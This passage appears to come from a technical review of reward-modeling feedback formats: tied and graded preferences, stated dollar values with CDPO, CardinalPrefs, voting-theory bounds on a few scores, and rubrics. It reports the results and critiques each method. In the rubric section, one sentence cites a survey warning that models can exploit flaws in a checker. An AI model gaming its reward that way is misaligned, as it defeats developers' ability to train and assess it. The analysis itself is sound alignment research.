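Liu and colleagues prove that finer preference grades, such as allowing ties, make a reward model less prone to fitting noise. For example, suppose 80% of people would choose A over B if they had to pick one. If a choice of A is recorded as 1 and a choice of B as 0, the labels average 0.8 and have a variance of 0.16. If raters can also declare a tie, recorded as 0.5, then 60% of labels could be 1 and 40% could be 0.5. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06.

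They also prove that the loss, averaged over unlimited data, is the same for every set of grades that meets their assumption. Finer grades therefore reduce the data needed but do not change what the reward model would eventually learn. Under this interpretation, any correction that everyone prefers should get the top grade from every annotator, whether it fixes a spelling mistake or a dangerous dose.

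The percentage assigned to a grade is also hard to justify. Liu and colleagues use 75% for "slightly better" in their proposed instructions and 80% in their experiments, while the lay summary of the 2025 conference version, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, uses 60%. In the Bradley-Terry model, these percentages correspond to score gaps of 1.1, 1.4 and 0.4, respectively.

In their experiments, the team used a large reward model to set the true probability for each pair, then drew labels from that probability. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that differed from the training data.

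| Training labels | Accuracy, Llama 3.2 1B | Accuracy, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two grades | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades, including a tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a tie option. On test data similar to the training data, all four kinds of label gave nearly the same accuracy. The simulated labels were designed to meet the theory's assumption, but labels from real raters may not meet it.

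The team also varied the share of ties in a dataset of 32,768 pairs. Ties did not consistently improve accuracy on RewardBench, but they brought the predicted probabilities much closer to the true ones. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the loss measured against the true probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. Ties likely helped because they pull scores together, whereas single labels make every preference look unanimous and so push scores apart without limit.

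### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked raters to put a price on the difference. A labeler ranks two answers and then enters the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. If w is this sum for moving from answer y to answer y′, the reward model minimises the total over all rows of

( r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w )²

Each row therefore has a finite target. If three labelers would pay $1, $2 and $6 for the same improvement, the fitted difference is the average, $3. Honest errors cancel out if they are as likely to be too high as too low. But if one labeler types 60 instead of 6, the average rises to $21.

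Their Theorem 4.2 is the positive counterpart of the impossibility theorem for plain comparisons. If the data cover every prompt and every pair of answers, and each sum equals the true difference in utility, then maximising the average fitted reward always produces the developer's most preferred feasible model. This is because the squared error is zero only when the fitted scores match the true ones up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant doesn't affect which model is chosen. The theorem doesn't show that people can supply accurate sums.

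Whitfill and Slocum also adapted the method to DPO and called the result CDPO. It resembles IPO, except that each row's target depends on the sum instead of being the same for every row. With β at 0.1, the target is to multiply the odds of the better answer by 2.7 if w is 0.1 and by about 22,000 if w is 1.

CDPO is equivalent to the full method only under the conditions that DPO needs, including a policy flexible enough to fit every prompt. When the policy cannot fit them all, squared error can favour the wrong trade-off. Suppose the policy can achieve either one improvement worth 3 or four worth 1 each. The four are worth more in total, but missing them adds 4 × 1² = 4 to the loss, while missing the larger one adds 3² = 9. CDPO would therefore favour the single improvement.

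### The CardinalPrefs dataset

Whitfill and Slocum collected judgements of more than 25,000 pairs of answers, mostly to ordinary chatbot prompts, and released them as CardinalPrefs. Five labelers, some undergraduates and others experienced freelancers, did the work for about $15 an hour. By their own rough estimate, adding a sum to each judgement made it take 6% to 10% longer. Only one labeler judged each pair in the training data. On a small separate set, the labelers agreed about 67% of the time.

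The paper gives one high-value and one low-value example, chosen at random from such cases. In the low-value example (0.13), both answers explain the term "nuclear family" correctly, but one is more formal and informative. In the high-value example (6.34), a full answer about data structures beats one that reads only "#NAME?". Spreadsheets show that error when they cannot interpret a formula, so the labeler may have been valuing the repair of a corrupted file.

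Whitfill and Slocum tested whether the sums contain useful information by training one model with CDPO and another with DPO, then using each to predict the sums for pairs that neither was trained on. CDPO's squared error was 55.92% lower. They conclude that the sums carry information about preference strength that a Bradley-Terry fit to plain choices does not recover.

Part of this gain could come from the loss function. Training on squared error pulls a model's uncertain predictions toward the average, while DPO doesn't train predictions to match the size of the sums. If DPO's predictions were as spread out as the true sums but unrelated to them, a model that always predicted the average sum would have 50% less squared error. It would be fairer to rescale DPO's predictions to fit the sums as closely as possible before comparing the two methods.

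Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley-Terry model implies a logistic distribution of values, whereas the real sums are more concentrated around their centre. This finding doesn't count against the model, because it assumes logistic noise in judging a single pair and makes no prediction about how differences in value vary between pairs.

### Three tests of training on stated values

In the first experiment, the most direct test of the theory, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeler could judge each model as a whole. The labeler compared the answers to each prompt, stated what the improvements were worth, and said which model they preferred overall. The researchers then used CDPO and DPO separately to choose a mixture of the two models, and counted a choice as correct if it gave more weight to the preferred one.

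CDPO was correct in 90.27% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.29%. The two methods chose differently in 48 cases. In 12 of these, the labeler had no preference, so both methods counted as correct. In the other 36, CDPO was correct 32 times and DPO 4 times.

This is good evidence that people's sums predict their own choices between small bundles of answers, but because the same person supplied both, it isn't independent evidence that the sums measure what improvements are worth. The researchers had also piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the advantage. Plain comparisons were enough to choose correctly in five cases out of six.

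The second experiment used a reward model as the true utility function. CDPO learned from the exact difference in reward between two answers, while DPO learned only which reward was higher. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with CDPO had an average reward 50% higher than one trained with DPO. CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after more than 14,000, and its advantage was greatest on pairs with large differences in reward.

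Whitfill and Slocum infer that stated values would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many. But the labels in their experiment contained no human error, and errors in the sums that real people state could remove much of the advantage. Error-free choices are also the least favourable case for DPO, because DPO relies on inconsistent choices to estimate distances. The experiment shows that a training method can make good use of accurate distances, but not whether people provide them.

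In the third experiment, they trained on the real CardinalPrefs data.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
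| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO ranks about as many pairs correctly as DPO, but it does better on the valuable pairs and worse on those about style, which fits the theory. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that CDPO directs training towards important improvements.

The figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. Both methods ranked held-out pairs little better than chance, and worse than chance on substance. The style figures exactly match 6 and 5 correct out of 9, so that group may have been very small. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the difference there is about ten wins, which could be due to chance.

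The results also depend heavily on β, the strength of the KL penalty. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%, but at 0.25 both ranked only 34% correctly. It is encouraging that CDPO did at least as well as DPO at every setting. But its accuracy ranged from 34% to 65%, so measuring how much the sums contributed will require larger tests, repeated several times.

### Money as a unit

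Whitfill and Slocum chose money because its units are familiar and $5 is worth five times as much as $1. The same ratio holds for utility only if each extra dollar is worth the same to a person, an assumption economists call quasi-linear utility. This is reasonable for small sums but fails for large ones, because nobody can pay more than they have. A labeler with $2,000 to spare can't offer $1 million to prevent a fatal overdose, so the sums understate the differences that matter most.

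The labelers also only stated what they would pay, without actually paying. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 review by James Murphy and colleagues as evidence that stated and real payments are not very different. In that review, the median ratio of stated to real value was 1.35, and a few ratios were many times higher. Uniform exaggeration does little harm, because multiplying every sum by 1.35 changes only the unit, but exaggeration that varies with the topic does more. If people overstate what they would pay for safety by a factor of three and for style by a factor of 1.2, training will give safety 2.5 times too much weight relative to style.

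A hypothetical payment for someone else's answer is also hard to interpret. The labeler is not the patient who asked about the drug, so the sum might reflect what the labeler would pay out of curiosity, what the patient would pay, or how serious the error seems.

Differences in wealth distort comparisons between people. Suppose two labelers would benefit equally from an improvement, but an extra dollar matters ten times as much to the poorer one. The richer labeler might offer $10 and the poorer one $1, and an average of the raw sums would give more weight to the richer person's tastes. To put labelers on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's sums by the standard deviation of those sums.

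The justification given for dividing each labeler's scores by a different number is that multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the best model unchanged. But the constant has to be the same for every prompt, and in CardinalPrefs each pair has only one labeler. Scaling each labeler's scores differently therefore changes how much an improvement on one prompt counts relative to an improvement on another, unless the true values have the same spread in every labeler's batch.

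| Labeler's batch | Sums offered | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | $10, $20, $30 | 1.2, 2.4, 3.7 |
| Trivia questions | $1, $2, $3 | 1.2, 2.4, 3.7 |

The correction works if the first labeler is simply richer, but if the medical improvements really matter ten times as much, it removes the information the developer paid for. Assigning thousands of pairs to each labeler at random would make the batches similar and largely solve this problem. As with ratings, random assignment would not help if one labeler cares more than another about all kinds of improvement.

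Whitfill and Slocum also asked labelers to value improvements relative to a reference improvement, set at 1, instead of in money. This avoids the effect of wealth, though labelers still have to agree on how much the reference improvement matters. The published results combine both kinds of judgement, so they don't show which unit works better.

### Repairing rankings with a few scores

A developer may not need a value for every answer. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (*Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, 2019) studied elections in which each voter ranks all the options and then states the value of a few of them. In their method, Acceptable Range Voting, the voter first states the value of their favourite. The method then searches the ranking for the last option worth at least half as much, the last worth at least a quarter as much, and so on.

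Each search starts in the middle of the ranking and halves the remaining list with every question, so finding one boundary among 1,024 options takes about ten questions. The method then gives every option between two boundaries the value of the lower one, and options below the last boundary zero. The winner is the option with the highest total over all voters.

With m options and k boundaries, the best option can be worth at most 2 × m^(1/(k+1)) times as much as the winner. This bound determines how far apart the boundaries should be. The boundaries fall at a half, a quarter and so on only when there are enough of them.

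| Options | Boundaries | Values each voter states, at most | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 5 | Factor of 8 |
| 16 | 3 | 13 | Factor of 4 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 11 | Factor of 64 |
| 1,024 | 9 | 91 | Factor of 4 |
| About 1 million | 19 | 381 | Factor of 4 |

The number of values each voter must state to keep the loss within a fixed factor grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of options. This saves a lot when there are many options, but little when there are 16. Each voter would then have to state 13 values to keep the loss within a factor of 4, while stating all 16 would identify the best option exactly.

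Asking far fewer questions can't give the same guarantee. *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (2022) proves that with two values per voter, every deterministic rule can lose a factor of at least order √m. Caragiannis and Fehrs show that keeping the loss below a fixed factor takes at least order log m values.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that collecting a small number of scores may be the most promising remedy for the limits of preference data, and they cite Acceptable Range Voting as proof that this can work. In their analogy the voters are prompts, so the method would need a full ranking of the model's strategies and a set of scores for every prompt. Each set would be small compared with the number of strategies, but a handful of scores for the whole dataset would not be enough.

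Even one score per prompt can expose a very bad case. In the proof's example, the top strategy was worth nearly 1 for one group of prompts and about 0.01 for the rest, and a rater who scored only the top strategy for each prompt would reveal the difference.

The questions demand more of raters than a comparison does. Whether one answer is at least half as good as another depends on where zero is, so the scores must be on a ratio scale, and they must use the same unit across prompts. The answers can be inexact. Amanatidis and colleagues show that if every stated value is wrong by at most a constant factor, such as two, the guarantee weakens by only a constant factor. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) treats stated values as predictions that may be completely wrong. It looks for rules that benefit from accurate predictions but keep most of the guarantee that rankings provide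 when the predictions are wrong.

Yes-or-no questions can also be used to estimate average values. Amanatidis and colleagues describe earlier work by Bhaskar and colleagues, in which voters say whether an option's value exceeds a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1. A voter who values an option at 0.7 will approve it 70% of the time, so with many voters the share of approvals approaches the average value. A developer could similarly ask raters whether an improvement is worth a randomly chosen price, instead of asking them to name one.

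### Scoring against written criteria

Rubrics, which many developers now use for training, also score each answer on its own, with written criteria that define the scale. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, notes that detailed guidelines can reduce the differences between raters that make ordinary scores unreliable.

Suppose a rubric for a question about a drug awards 10 points for the correct dose, 4 for a warning about interactions and 1 for plain language. An answer with the correct dose in plain language but no warning scores 11, and one with a wrong dose, a warning and plain language scores 5. The judge only has to decide whether each criterion is met, which is easier than judging how much better one answer is. Whoever chose the weights set the 6-point gap between the answers, much as error weights set the distances between translations.

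A developer can inspect these weights, debate them and apply them consistently to thousands of answers, which is difficult with one rater's impression that an answer is "much better". But the weights need to mean the same thing across prompts. If a poem's rubric also has 15 points, or if the developer converts every score to a percentage, a perfect poem counts as much as a fully correct answer about the drug.

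A rubric also covers only the qualities its author thought of, whereas a rater who compares two answers can react to anything in them. If no criterion mentions invented references, an answer that contains them loses no marks, and training may make such answers more common. The survey warns that models can exploit flaws in a checker and that AI judges have biases. It adds that combining several scores into one reward hides trade-offs, such as the one between helpfulness and factual accuracy.

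Developers can combine the two approaches by using comparisons to choose the criteria, since comparisons can show which criteria predict people's choices. The 2026 study of AI research reports, for example, used experts' preferences to learn rubrics for particular questions. But if a developer also fits the weights to people's choices, the distances once again depend on how consistently people choose.

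### Datasets with more than one format

Some datasets record several kinds of judgement about the same answers, which lets researchers compare the judgements. CardinalPrefs contains both choices and stated values. HelpSteer2 has ratings of separate qualities, and its team later added graded comparisons. According to the survey, OpenAssistant Conversations includes rankings as well as ratings of several qualities, and MultiPref records how confident raters were.

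HelpSteer3 combines graded comparisons with written comments. The survey used it to measure how much each kind of feedback helps to predict which answer most raters preferred. One rater's plain choice supplied most of the information, and the grade and comments added only a little. This supports using plain choices to find the majority's favourite. But the test couldn't show the main benefit of grades, because it only measured how well feedback predicts which answer won. A grade could perfectly distinguish a correction worth 100 from one worth 0.2 without improving that prediction.

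A second analysis in the survey measured how much raters' written comments revealed about the strength of their preferences. The comments provided 0.89 bits of information beyond what the choice revealed, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled them between raters. One bit is enough to separate two equally common grades of strength without error. The comments may partly repeat the grade in words, since a rater who marks an answer "slightly better" is likely to write the same thing. But where the comments describe the error, a developer can use them to check whether "much better" meant a wrong dose or an untidy list.
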